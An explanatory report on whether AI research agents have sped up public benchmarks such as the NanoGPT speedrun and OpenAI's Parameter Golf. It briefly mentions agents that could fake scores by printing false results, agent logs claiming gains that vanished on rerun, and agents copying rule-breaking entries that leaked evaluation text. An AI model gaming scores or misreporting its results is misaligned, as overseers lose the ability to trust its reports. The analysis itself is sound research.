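# Has automated AI research sped up progress on public benchmarks? The evidence and the problem of saturation

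## What it would mean for automated research to speed up a benchmark

An automated research loop is an AI agent that repeatedly proposes a change to a program, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next, with little or no human input. The agent is a large language model with access to a computer, and the program is usually a script that trains another, much smaller language model on text. Since 2025, several teams have used such loops on public benchmarks, which are tests with fixed rules and a published list of best results, and agents have set some of the records. It is harder to tell whether agents have sped up progress, because nobody can observe how the same benchmark would have progressed without them, and because some benchmarks have far more room left for improvement than others.

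### One turn of the loop

The best-known loop is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. The project is small, with three files that matter. A person writes the first, which contains instructions in plain English. The second holds the data preparation and scoring code, which the agent may not change. The third is the training script, where the agent may change anything, including the model's design, the batch size, and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights after each batch of text).

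In one turn the agent edits the script, perhaps to raise the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. It then runs the script, which trains a model for exactly five minutes on one graphics chip and reports a score in bits per byte. The score is a form of validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text it was not trained on, so lower is better. If the score is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it in the next turn. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version. At five minutes a run, the agent can do about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight.

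Automated research agents discard most of the changes they try. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,197 trials on three training tasks, of which the agents kept 45. Another 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and the rest crashed, ran over budget or broke some other limit. Ning and colleagues also kept all the scoring outside the code that the agents could edit, because the easiest way for an agent to get a better score is to make its code print a false one.

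### How a speedrun keeps score

Karpathy's loop fixes the training time and scores the loss, whereas a speedrun fixes the loss and rewards the shortest time. The NanoGPT speedrun, which has the longest public record of any contest of this kind, began from a 45-minute baseline in May 2024. Under the rules in *modded-nanogpt* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model, in practice one about the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its validation loss is 3.28 or less. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word), so 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. By July 2026 the record was 1.32 minutes, according to *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026).

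Entrants may change almost anything except the training and validation text. They also may not switch on extra compiler settings, some of which save a few seconds of training but add half an hour of preparation. Because the final loss varies between runs of the same script, entrants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of p<0.01, that the average loss meets the target. The organisers waive that test for entries that change only how efficiently the code runs.

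The official times depend partly on the timing rules and the hardware. The clock starts only after compilation and a warm-up on dummy data. When the organisers changed the timing rules in early 2025, the 21st record went from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, although the method was the same. Times also vary between machines, so the organisers calculate a new record by subtracting the entrant's measured saving from the standing record. In an example from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, the standing record was 86.10 seconds, but the next entrant could only reproduce it at 86.74. The entrant's changes cut that to 86.22, a saving of 0.52 seconds, so the new official record was 85.58. Four records from mid-2025 stand although Jordan and colleagues think they probably all missed the target by about 0.001, likely because of an organiser's own earlier change. These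 discrepancies don't cast doubt on a fall from 45 minutes to under two, but they matter a good deal when assessing a contribution of half a percent.

A newer version of the contest, the optimizer track, scores entries by the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, rather than by training time. Entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The score therefore excludes gains from faster code and keeps those from better learning methods.

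### Improvement, cost and acceleration

People who discuss agents and benchmarks tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that agents can improve results on a benchmark, that they do so more cheaply than people, and that results are improving faster than they would have without agents.

A starting program and a better one that the agent produced are enough to show improvement, provided the gain is real and the agent did not already know the answer. Both conditions fail easily. An agent that keeps the best of many noisy measurements will report progress even when there is none. If run times vary by about 0.3% by chance, and an agent tries a hundred edits that do nothing, timing each once, the best of them will look roughly 0.75% faster than the original. METR saw this with two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose logs showed progress on the NanoGPT speedrun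 that disappeared entirely when METR ran the final programs again. The second condition can fail because an agent that starts from an old record may have read the later ones during training, in which case its improvements are partly recall.

Comparing the cost of automated and human research requires an estimate for each. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the speedrun and estimated that each 1% cut in training time takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, though it calls this figure highly uncertain. An agent's cost includes the graphics chips as well as the model, and in METR's runs the experiments made up most of it. The comparison also depends on the budget, because agents so far have tended to make their gains early and then level off.

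Showing that automated research sped up a benchmark requires a counterfactual estimate of how the benchmark would have progressed without it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows why beating the human record isn't enough. The company's agents brought the optimizer track down to 2,930 steps when the best human entry stood at 2,990. But people were also lowering the record over the same weeks, had at one point overtaken the agents' earlier results, and had published the methods on which the agents built. We can't tell from the record whether people would have reached 2,930 steps ten days later or a year later without the agents, so we can't tell how much the agents sped up progress.

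The counterfactual is also hard to estimate because an agent's record can change what people do next. They may stop looking for improvements where the agent looked, so that some of its gain replaces gains they would have made. Or they may extend its method, in which case its effect is larger than the gain listed for it in the table. Selection is another problem. METR pointed out in an April 2026 analysis of the speedrun that the public history contains only the attempts that worked, and that the entries naming an AI agent also name a human, with no account of who directed the work or how much computing it took.

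A cheap agent doesn't necessarily speed up a benchmark, since it may find only what people were about to post. An expensive agent could still speed one up if its owner has computing to spare. Prime Intellect, for example, used about 14,000 chip-hours for its experiments, on chips that would otherwise have sat idle. People working with AI assistants could also speed up a benchmark without any agent setting a record alone. METR thinks the most informative test would compare people with and without AI help on the same problem, but says that such an experiment is hard to organise. Without one, the evidence comes from partial substitutes, such as trends before and after agents arrived.

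### Measuring the rate

A trend needs a unit, and seconds are a bad one. Cutting a run from 100 seconds to 90 saves ten seconds and cutting one from 10 to 9 saves one, yet both remove a tenth of the training time and both are the same gain. The proportional rate treats them so. It is the percentage by which a record falls in a given period, and for longer stretches the convenient form is a logarithm:

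rate = ln(time at the start ÷ time at the end) ÷ length of the period

Both ln(100/90) and ln(10/9) equal 0.105. The logarithms of successive speedups can also be added to give the total speedup. Ten successive cuts of 10% leave 35% of the original time, whereas adding the percentages would imply that no time is left.

Some evidence suggests that this unit matches the work involved. METR found that the human effort behind each 1% reduction stayed about level while the NanoGPT record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. One percent was 1.8 seconds at the start of that period and 0.9 at the end, so a chart in seconds would show researchers' productivity halving, even though METR's estimate suggests it stayed about the same.

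Even in the right unit, a change in the rate of progress is weak evidence about automation. The NanoGPT record stood at 2.997 minutes in February 2025 and had improved by only 1%, to 2.966, by the end of May. Then it fell by 20% between mid-July and early October. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes behind the fall, with rough estimates of half a second to four seconds saved by each. An AI system is credited in one record from that period, which cut the time from 2.656 to 2.625 minutes, about a twentieth of the whole fall on the logarithmic scale. The agents' visible share of the speedup was therefore small, though contributors may have had unrecorded help from AI assistants. If the same speedup had come a year later, when agents were common, people might have credited it to them.

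Proportional rates can be compared over time within one benchmark, but they are hard to compare between benchmarks. Ning and colleagues ran the same kind of loop on three tasks and gained 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59%, but the first figure is a reduction in loss, the second a rise in a composite test score and the third a reduction in running time. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring its loss near zero, and a 1% reduction in loss may be a much bigger achievement than a 1% reduction in running time.

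### Ceiling, headroom and saturation

A benchmark's ceiling is the best result possible under its rules. In a speedrun, this is the shortest possible time or the fewest possible steps. Headroom is the gap between the current best result and the ceiling. A benchmark is saturated when so little headroom remains that better systems or methods barely change the score.

These ideas are easiest to apply to a score such as percent correct. Nobody can exceed 100%, and a test on which the best systems get 97% has at most three points left, fewer if some of the official answers are wrong. Even here, saturation takes some care to pin down. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require two things: the top systems must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be close to the ceiling. If only the first holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. They measure the crowding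 at the top with an index,

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

and they compute the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, so that very large tests do not dominate. By this measure 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks that they studied were saturated.

On a test with 10,000 questions, if the best system scores 95% and the fifth 94%, S is about 0.91, which counts as very high saturation. If they score 40% and 39%, S rises to about 0.98, even though most of the test remains unsolved. The index measures how close the top scores are, so it can be high whether the systems have finished the test or are all stuck on it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that reliable estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rarely available.

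The difficulty is worse for benchmarks measured in time, because they have no equivalent of a 100% score. The minimum time for the NanoGPT speedrun is above zero, but no one can say much more about it with confidence. The record has more than halved since the spring of 2025, when progress was flat and three minutes looked very much like the floor.

Headroom matters so much because the same agent can make a large gain on one program and a small gain on another. Suppose an agent knows ten independent tricks, each of which cuts training time by 5%. It can use all ten on an untuned program that takes 100 seconds, cutting the time to about 60 seconds, a gain of 40%. If people had already used nine of the tricks on the program, the same agent could add only the tenth, for a gain of 5%.

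*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) ran a single-agent version of Karpathy's loop from two starting points. Starting from the ordinary code, the agent went from 0.998 bits per byte to about 0.978 in 65 experiments. When it started from a version that other agents had already tuned to 0.9777, all 100 of its attempts failed.

The tuned program still had room for improvement. Gao and colleagues gave the same starting point to their own system, a team of agents that share results and criticise one another's proposals. It logged seven improvements in 93 experiments, or six without a re-measurement of the starting program, and reached 0.9730. The first improvement changed the order of two operations inside the model, an edit that the single agent never proposed in its hundred tries. The single agent had run out of ideas, but its log of failures could not have shown whether that was the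 reason it stopped improving or whether the program had reached its limit.

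## The NanoGPT speedrun: two years of records and the first ones credited to agents

The NanoGPT speedrun also seemed saturated to some observers in the first half of 2025, when the record stalled near three minutes, but it fell to 6.7 seconds in October 2026. Agents set their first records between those dates. The organisers publish the time, date and author of each record, so we can compare the pace before and after agents began setting records.

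### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

The contest began with Karpathy's program for reproducing GPT-2. Within nine days, a better learning rate and a newer way of encoding word positions cut its training time from 45 minutes to 31.4. The table in *Modded-NanoGPT* shows no further improvement until October 2024. Then, in under four months, about ten people set 19 records and brought the time down to 2.933 minutes. Most of the time saved in the contest's first year and a half came from needing less training text. By autumn 2025 the program needed 0.73 billion tokens to reach the target, down from 10 billion for the original.

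During the stall that followed, progress continued on the organisers' second track, which uses a model about three times as large. The record there fell from 29.3 to 24.5 minutes between January and April 2025. Part of that 16% reduction came from a compiler setting that the main track forbids. Still, three of the four people who set those records had earlier set records on the main track, so the main track probably stalled partly because people were working on the second one instead.

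The main record began to fall again on 13 July 2025. It reached 140.7 seconds in late October, 99.3 seconds in January 2026 and about 86 seconds in March. Progress slowed in the spring, and the record stood at 81.2 seconds in late May. In June the company Recursive reported, in slides published by AI Engineer (2026), that its automated system had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Bakouch's July figure of 1.32 minutes (about 79 seconds) is higher, so it probably excludes that run.

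By late October 2026 the record was 39.9 seconds, and Herman Brunborg then cut it to 6.7. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the method, which gives the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, or short runs of consecutive tokens. Brunborg calls this a larger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. That is true of the relative speedup, since the others together made training about 5.4 times as fast and this one made it 6 times as fast again, but the others removed more time, 174 seconds compared with 33.

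### What the contestants changed

The third record came from Muon, an optimizer. Most optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients (a gradient gives the direction in which to move each weight to lower the loss) and use it to decide each step. For a layer whose weights form a matrix, this average is also a matrix. A few patterns of change in it are usually much stronger than the rest, so the layer mostly learns those. Muon makes the patterns about equally strong before taking the step. The average can be written as G = USVᵀ, where U and V contain the patterns and S contains their strengths. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, in which every strength is 1.

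Calculating U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, then performs five rounds of matrix multiplication, each of which turns a strength s into

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

After five rounds, strengths of 1 and 0.1 become about 0.70 and 0.71, so the tenfold difference between them almost disappears. Other values end up between about 0.7 and 1.1, but *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that this unevenness doesn't matter in practice. A model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each token as one trained with Adam, the standard optimizer, and Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. Developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2.

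The twelfth record came from using FlexAttention, an existing tool in PyTorch, the library the speedrun program runs on. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, and the computation it needs grows with the number of pairs it compares. With FlexAttention, a programmer specifies which pairs matter, and the tool generates fast code that skips the others. This let a contestant replace dense attention over 1,024 tokens with selective attention over about 64,000, and the time fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes.

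Two later ideas originated in the contest itself. A model has several attention "heads" that work in parallel, each comparing tokens in its own way. Paired-head attention (record 58) pairs up the heads in some layers so that the two in each pair no longer work separately. The bigram hash embedding (record 62) adds a second lookup table to the model. The usual table has a row of numbers for each token, and the new one has rows for pairs of neighbouring tokens. There are about 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many to store, so a formula assigns each pair to one of about 250,000 rows. Some pairs share a row, but few of the common ones do. The model adds the pair's row to its calculations at every layer.

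That change let ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, cut 165 of 1,765 training steps. Together with a small bug fix, this reduced the time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds. The gain was large enough that ClassicLarry checked whether the model had access to the tokens it was meant to predict, by replacing the input text with random numbers. The loss then stayed around 10.8 throughout training. That is the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to all 50,304 possible tokens, so the model did not have access to the answers.

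### How much came from deep ideas

METR's April 2026 analysis covers the first 77 records, set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast. A METR researcher, working with the coding agent Claude Code, rated each record on depth and origin. For depth, upgrading a library or tuning a setting is shallow, and adapting a method in a way that takes expertise is moderate. A new idea, or a non-obvious one from another field, is deep, and new research that others adopt widely is a breakthrough. Origin is whether the idea was imported from a paper or library, adapted with significant changes, or invented in the contest.

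Shallow and moderate records together account for a 21-fold speedup. Since speedups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5, or roughly a tenth of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times, or about 55%, 32% and 13% of the total on the same scale.

This accounting probably undervalues the deep ideas, because it credits a record only with the time it saved when it was set. Muon's own record cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26. Record 4 improved Muon, and record 6 spread its work over the eight chips. Crediting Muon with those gains too raises its factor to 1.6. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement, and many records combine several changes.

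Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, Muon, because contestants were still catching up with published research. Since then, a third of the records have come from inventions. Agents joined after people had already used much of the best published material, so timing partly explains a low count of large gains from them.

### The four records credited to agents

METR found four records that name an AI agent alongside a person. Companies built all four agents specifically for research and optimization, and none was a general coding assistant.

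Hiverge's agent set record 32, the first credited to an agent, on 11 September 2025. It made the optimizer process many weight matrices at once, stored more numbers in a faster 16-bit format, and changed the gates on skip connections, which carry the output of early layers directly to later ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates that the first two changes saved half a second each and the third saved one second. The total of two seconds is close to the official saving of 1.9 seconds, or 1.2%.

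Record 60 came from Locus, a system built by the company Intology. The speedrun program limits the range of the model's raw scores, then calculates the loss. Locus combined these two steps in one kernel, a small program that runs on the graphics chip, so the chip doesn't have to store the intermediate results and fetch them again. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) puts the gain at 0.9%.

Bicker's own agent, Aster, set record 69 in early 2026 by cutting the training time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, or 1.6%. It too worked on kernels, changing how they load data from memory and removing repeated calculations. Bicker reports that this took eight iterations.

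Station, from Dualverse AI, set record 72. It raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter stretches of text. It also found a bug, missed by people for months, in which a setting for the size of the attention window had no effect in the compiled program. The eight records after Aster's, including Station's, were improvements of about 1.3% on average.

These gains are typical of the period. The 46 records from Hiverge's through March 2026 also averaged about 1.3%. The three agent gains with a published figure total 3.7%, equivalent to roughly $9,000 of human work at METR's estimate of $2,500 per 1%.

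Much of the agents' work made the same calculation run faster. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach had AI models estimate how many arithmetic operations each record needed, and concluded that nearly all of the contest's speedup came from doing less arithmetic. By that estimate, better use of the hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1. This looks low, since two PyTorch upgrades and one switch to 16-bit numbers alone give a factor of nearly 1.2. It may be a net figure, if some of the new designs saved arithmetic but used the chips less efficiently. Even so, the agents mostly worked on hardware efficiency, which had produced the smaller part of the contest's gains.

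METR rated all four agent records as shallow or moderate in depth, and as imported or adapted rather than invented. It doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. Four records are also weak evidence. If agents invented things as often as the whole field has since January 2025, in about one record in three, a set of four would still contain no invention about one time in five. Depth is also a poor measure of Station's discovery of the bug, because the fix was simple but many capable people had looked at the code without seeing that it needed one.

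### Missing failures and shared credit

The record table leaves out failed attempts, a flaw known as survivorship bias, so we can't use it to calculate a success rate or a cost per success for either agents or people.

One human entry shows how much the records leave out. In May 2026 three Yale students cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds as a class project, and one of them, djdumpling (2026), described what went wrong along the way in *modded nanoGPT WR*. They tried a couple of dozen changes. About a third failed on the first run, and most of the others proved useless or harmful when the students repeated the runs. Several new optimizers needed more than 1,500 steps to become effective, which is more than the whole contest run. Another change made each step faster but lost more time than it saved, because the program had to recompile three times.

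The successful change removes the part of each attention head's output that repeats what the model already holds about the current token. At first the students removed all of it, and every run finished just above the target loss. They then let each head learn how much to remove, which lowered the loss enough to cut 30 of the 1,440 training steps. The final edit was about 15 lines. The students had one success in a couple of dozen attempts, or about 4%. Ning and colleagues' agents had a similar rate on other tasks, with 45 successes in 1,197 attempts, though a student's attempt could include several rewrites and an agent's was a single run.

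Aster's eight iterations are therefore a poor measure of how much work its record took. Bicker describes a run that succeeded, and we can't tell how many others there were. On a different task in the same paper, the winning run of 70 iterations began from a program that Aster had found in an earlier run of 94. The failures would be hard to interpret even if contestants published them all. ClassicLarry reported that three-token versions of the bigram table hadn't helped, but warned others against giving up on them: "In an execution driven field, negative results are close to meaningless."

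Credit is just as unclear. The people named beside the four agents may have only submitted the code, or they may have chosen the problem, rejected bad ideas and restarted the agent when it got stuck. AI also contributes to records credited to humans. The Yale students' record counts as human, although they took some of their ideas from long research sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agent-credited records are therefore a poor measure of AI's total contribution and could overstate or understate it.

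### Did the record fall faster after agents arrived?

The table below gives the proportional rate for each period as a percentage per month, converted from the logarithmic form. The times come from *Modded-NanoGPT* up to October 2025, then from METR for March 2026, Bakouch for July and Brunborg for October. The March and July figures have no exact date, so the calculation uses the middle of each month.

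| Period | Record at start and end | Fall per month |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 45 to 2.93 min | 29% |
| 1 February to 12 July 2025 | 3.00 to 2.97 min | 0.2% |
| 12 July to 10 September 2025 | 2.97 to 2.66 min | 5% |
| 10 September (eve of the first agent record) to 24 October 2025 | 2.66 to 2.35 min | 8% |
| 24 October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 min | 10% |
| March to July 2026 | 1.43 to 1.32 min | 2% |
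| July to 27 October 2026 | 79 to 39.9 s | 18% |
| 28 October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 s | one record |

When the total speedup was about thirtyfold, Gundlach wrote that progress had recently accelerated. The table supports this when recent progress is compared with the first half of 2025. It also shows that the rise began two months before the first agent record, and that even at 10% a month, progress was much slower than in 2024.

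The rise came from more frequent records, since the typical record didn't get any bigger. The 17 records from July to October 2025 averaged 1.4% each, and so did the 36 from then until March. The next four, set before the Yale students' entry, averaged about 1.2%. Records came at about five a month in the first of those periods, nearly eight in the second and about two in the third. A chart of record time against record number wouldn't show this change in frequency. The count is a rough guide, because contestants can split an improvement into several entries or combine several into one, but it suggests that the pace depended mainly on how much effort people and agents put in.

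Agents' visible share of that effort was small. If Station's gain was average, the four agent records made up about 8% of the progress between September 2025 and March 2026. Without them, the record time would have fallen by 8.9% a month instead of 9.6%. This estimate simply subtracts the agents' gains, so it ignores how their records changed what people did next. It also leaves out any help AI assistants gave with the other records, and that contribution could be much larger.

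One person can have a bigger effect than all four agents. ClassicLarry first appears in the table on 13 July 2025, the day the stall ended, and set nine of the next 17 records. Those nine account for 58% of the progress up to late October.

Whether progress sped up after the first agent record depends heavily on the dates compared. The record time fell by 17% a month over the whole period before that record and by 10% a month from then until 27 October 2026, so progress seems to have slowed. Starting the first period in February 2025 lowers its rate to under 2% a month, and progress then seems to have become about six times as fast. Extending the second period by one day, to include Brunborg's record, raises its rate from 10% to 21%, which is higher than the rate for the whole period before agents. That record, listed under a person's name, cut the time by the same proportion as about 130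 records of the usual size combined.

Progress was slow from March to July 2026, even though the available models were better than the ones behind the four earlier records. This suggests that agents weren't having a large effect at that time, but few people were submitting entries either. The record time then halved between July and late October. That drop is large enough to matter, but we can't tell from the times alone whether it came from agents, people, or people using AI.

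## Large gains on lightly optimised programs: autoresearch, Parameter Golf and Anthropic's training-code test

By the time agents began setting records on the NanoGPT speedrun, people had been tuning its program for more than a year, and the agents improved it by 1% or 2% at a time. METR's tests of agents on that program found gains of 1 to 1.5%. In the spring of 2026, agents made much larger gains on three programs that people had worked on far less. They cut the training time of one by 18% in two rounds, helped to lower the loss of another by 14% in six weeks, and made the third about 52 times as fast.

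### Autoresearch and the nanochat leaderboard

Nanochat is Karpathy's program for training a small chatbot from scratch, and the script that comes with autoresearch is a cut-down version of it. Nanochat has a leaderboard modelled on the NanoGPT speedrun, but with a larger model and a different target. Entrants train a model on eight H100 chips until it beats the largest GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of skills such as science knowledge and reading comprehension. OpenAI needed 168 hours to train that GPT-2 in 2019. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying at the end of January 2026 that nanochat could train a comparable model in 3.04 hours, and that many of the latest improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun.

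In early March, Karpathy set an agent to work on nanochat's 12-layer model, which trains in about five minutes. Over two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026), a blog post about Karpathy's announcement, the same changes cut the training time of the leaderboard's 24-layer model from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

Several of the changes corrected omissions. Nanochat normalises the vectors that attention uses to score how well tokens match, which limits how far apart the scores can be. The program lacked a multiplier to spread the scores out again, so the model divided its attention among too many tokens until the agent added one. The agent also found that nanochat had no regularisation (a constraint that stops weights from growing too large) on its value embeddings, which are extra lookup tables that feed into attention,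 and that some layers couldn't look back over enough tokens. The other changes were ordinary tuning of the optimiser's settings, the schedule for shrinking the weights during training, and the weights' starting values. Karpathy said the improvements were real but weren't novel research.

The move from 12 layers to 24 is the best evidence that the gains were real. Some of the 20 changes may have looked good only by luck, and others may help only a small model. The 24-layer run tested all 20 together on a model that the agent hadn't used to choose them. Nanochat makes transfer easier because the user sets only the number of layers, and the program calculates the width, learning rates and length of training from it. But some settings don't transfer. In February, Karpathy cut the leaderboard time 5% by doubling the batch size for a 26-layer model, whereas agents working on five-minute runs have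 gained by halving it.

A second round followed within a week. *Nanochat*, an independent guide to the code, dates it to 14 March and gives the new time as 1.65 hours. This round included more tuning and two changes to the model's design. "Smear" mixes some of the previous token's embedding (the row of numbers that represents it) into the current token's. "Backout" subtracts the output of a middle layer from later ones, to remove information the model no longer needs. Together, the two rounds cut the time by 18%. In June, CLS (2026) announced in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that Recursive's system had achieved the best result yet on nanochat.

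### How well tuned was nanochat?

According to gu-log, the 11% gain from the first round was very large for code that an expert had already tuned carefully by hand. Karpathy has done this kind of work for about twenty years, and nanochat had inherited many of the speedrun's ideas.

The leaderboard's history suggests otherwise. It was less than six weeks old when the agent's entry appeared, and only two people had contributed to it. Karpathy wrote in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, an account of the first entry, that further improvements were "still quite possible". In the following week he cut the time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours by using 8-bit arithmetic and larger batches. The agent's 11% gain was therefore not far above the 9% Karpathy had recently achieved by hand in a week, though the agent presumably saved him a lot of effort.

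The biggest step came on 4 March, when a switch to a different collection of training text cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. On a logarithmic scale, this switch accounts for half of the fall from 3.04 to 1.65 hours, and the two rounds of autoresearch together account for a third. The switch came only five days before the agent's first entry, so some settings may still have suited the old text better than the new, leaving the agent some easy gains.

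Results on the published autoresearch script also suggest that it had a lot of room for improvement. Karpathy's chart of an early run shows that the agent kept 15 changes in 83 experiments. Judging by the chart's labels, which Garry's List reproduces, these were mostly changes to settings, such as learning rates, warm-up length and how far back some layers can look. The first improvement was to halve the batch size. Agents run by Gao and colleagues also began with this change, which lowered the loss by 0.0090 bits per byte and made up nearly two-thirds of the gain from their first four improvements. It helps because each run lasts exactly five minutes, and halving the batch size gives the model about twice as many updates in that time from about the same amount of text. Anyone tuning the script for five-minute runs would probably have tried this early, so it seems that nobody had tuned it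 much.

*Rehearse* (2026) reports repeated runs of the loop, with 30 minutes per experiment instead of five. Over 100 experiments, a plain loop lowered the loss by 7.1%, averaged over five attempts. Gao and colleagues' single agent had gained 2% in 65 experiments on nominally the same task, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the time limit and the rest of the set-up. After 30 experiments, the plain loop had gained only 3.3%, while a more elaborate system, which proposes several ideas, predicts which will work best and stores what it learns, had gained 8.9%. The system took this early lead on nanochat, but its advantage came later on two other tasks, where no single change dominates. An agent's score on nanochat may therefore depend largely on how soon it finds one particular change. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) likewise reports that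 a single agent working on the script tends to get stuck after trying the obvious changes to settings.

If most of the gains come from settings, finding them may not require a language model. In *The Karpathy Loop*, Fortune journalist Kahn (2026) reports that some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods that search for better settings and model designs, often by random variation or simulated evolution. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because an agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Both sides are partly right here. A conventional search could have found a better batch size or learning rate, but it can only adjust what a programmer has already made adjustable, and the attention multiplier was missing from nanochat.

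So the agent mostly found oversights in a well-designed program that had received little systematic tuning. METR lists the nanochat speedup among anecdotes about what agents can do alone, which seems fair because nobody gave a person the same two days and chips for comparison.

### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest involved far more people. Under OpenAI's official terms it ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants competed to train the best language model that would fit into 16 megabytes, including the training code, with at most ten minutes of training on eight H100 chips. The score was in bits per byte on text that the model hadn't seen:

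bits per byte = average loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Dividing by the number of bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. OpenAI's baseline, a nine-layer model, scored 1.2244. The winner, codemath3000, scored 1.0565, which is 14% lower, according to *OpenAI Parameter Golf* by Runpod, which supplied the computing. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives 1.058 as the best verified score from before the deadline. It also mentions a 1.057 entry from the following day, probably the winner, which OpenAI accepted too.

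OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using coding agents. Paudel and Sheshappanavar divide the contest into three phases. The table below converts their scores into daily rates.

| Period | Best verified score at start and end | Fall per day |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 23 March | 1.224 to 1.119 | 1.8% |
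| 23 March to 22 April | 1.119 to 1.064 | 0.17% |
| 22 to 30 April | 1.064 to 1.058 | 0.07% |

More than 60% of the improvement came in the first five days. Part of the later slowdown was inevitable, since the loss can't fall to zero. But the early progress was also unusually easy. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe the baseline as deliberately naive, and Runpod says OpenAI meant people to beat it. Even on a separate track for unconventional designs, half of the leaderboard entries beat it.

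One early gain came from a better way of measuring the score, with no change to the model. The baseline's evaluation code cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the model had almost no context for the first tokens in each block and only about 512 tokens of context on average. Contestants instead moved the block along 64 tokens at a time and scored only the newest 64, so each scored token had at least 960 tokens before it. This takes 16 times as much computing at evaluation, but it lowered the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the improvement in the whole contest.

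Another early gain came from storing each weight in six bits instead of eight. This freed about 4 megabytes, which contestants used to add two more layers and widen the existing ones. Later they enlarged the vocabulary from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, which raised the average length of a token from 2.4 bytes to 3.7. By the formula above, this would have cut the score by 35% if the model had predicted the longer tokens as well as the short ones. The actual gain was much smaller, because longer tokens are harder to predict and the larger vocabulary takes up space.

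It's hard to tell from the submissions which techniques mattered. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of entries with and without each technique. GPTQ, a method for rounding weights to fewer bits, seemed to lower the score by 0.155. But among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, those with GPTQ did slightly worse on average than those without it. Most strong entries combined GPTQ with many other improvements, while many entries without it dated from the first weeks, so the difference in the first comparison included the effects of those other improvements.

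### How invalid entries spread

Contestants could use evaluation text to improve their models once that text had been scored. In one accepted method, the program scores a passage and then trains the model on it before moving on to the next. Training on the passage first would show the model the answers. The valid and invalid versions differ only in the order of these two steps, and OpenAI says methods like this needed careful review.

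Many submissions probably broke the rules. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because they suspected that information from the validation text had leaked into them. OpenAI reports that when entries that broke the rules scored unusually well, other participants' agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. An agent that chooses its starting point by score is especially likely to pick an invalid entry, because such an entry can easily have the best score available.

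The number of submissions made this harder to control. At times OpenAI received hundreds a day, too many to inspect by hand, so it built a bot using Codex, its coding agent, to flag entries for human review. Participants also made tools that helped others check whether their work followed the rules.

A problem in one entry could carry over to later entries that built on it. In late April, cocohearts proposed in *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard* that three entries be left out because of doubts about their validity or origin. Codemath3000 replied that a later entry built on one of them. The same update added six entries at a significance level of p<0.25, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun requires p<0.01, so luck may explain some of the small gains late in the contest.

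Unverified scores may also have distorted the analysis of techniques. Among strong entries, Paudel and Sheshappanavar found a large benefit from only one technique, n-gram backoff, which mixes the model's predictions with statistics about short runs of tokens. The average improvement was 0.080. Every entry in that comparison scored below 1.10, so the ones with n-gram backoff must have averaged below 1.02, much better than the winning score. The estimated benefit must therefore come largely from scores that the organisers never verified. These entries are weak evidence for n-gram methods, although Brunborg's later record on the NanoGPT speedrun shows that such methods can work.

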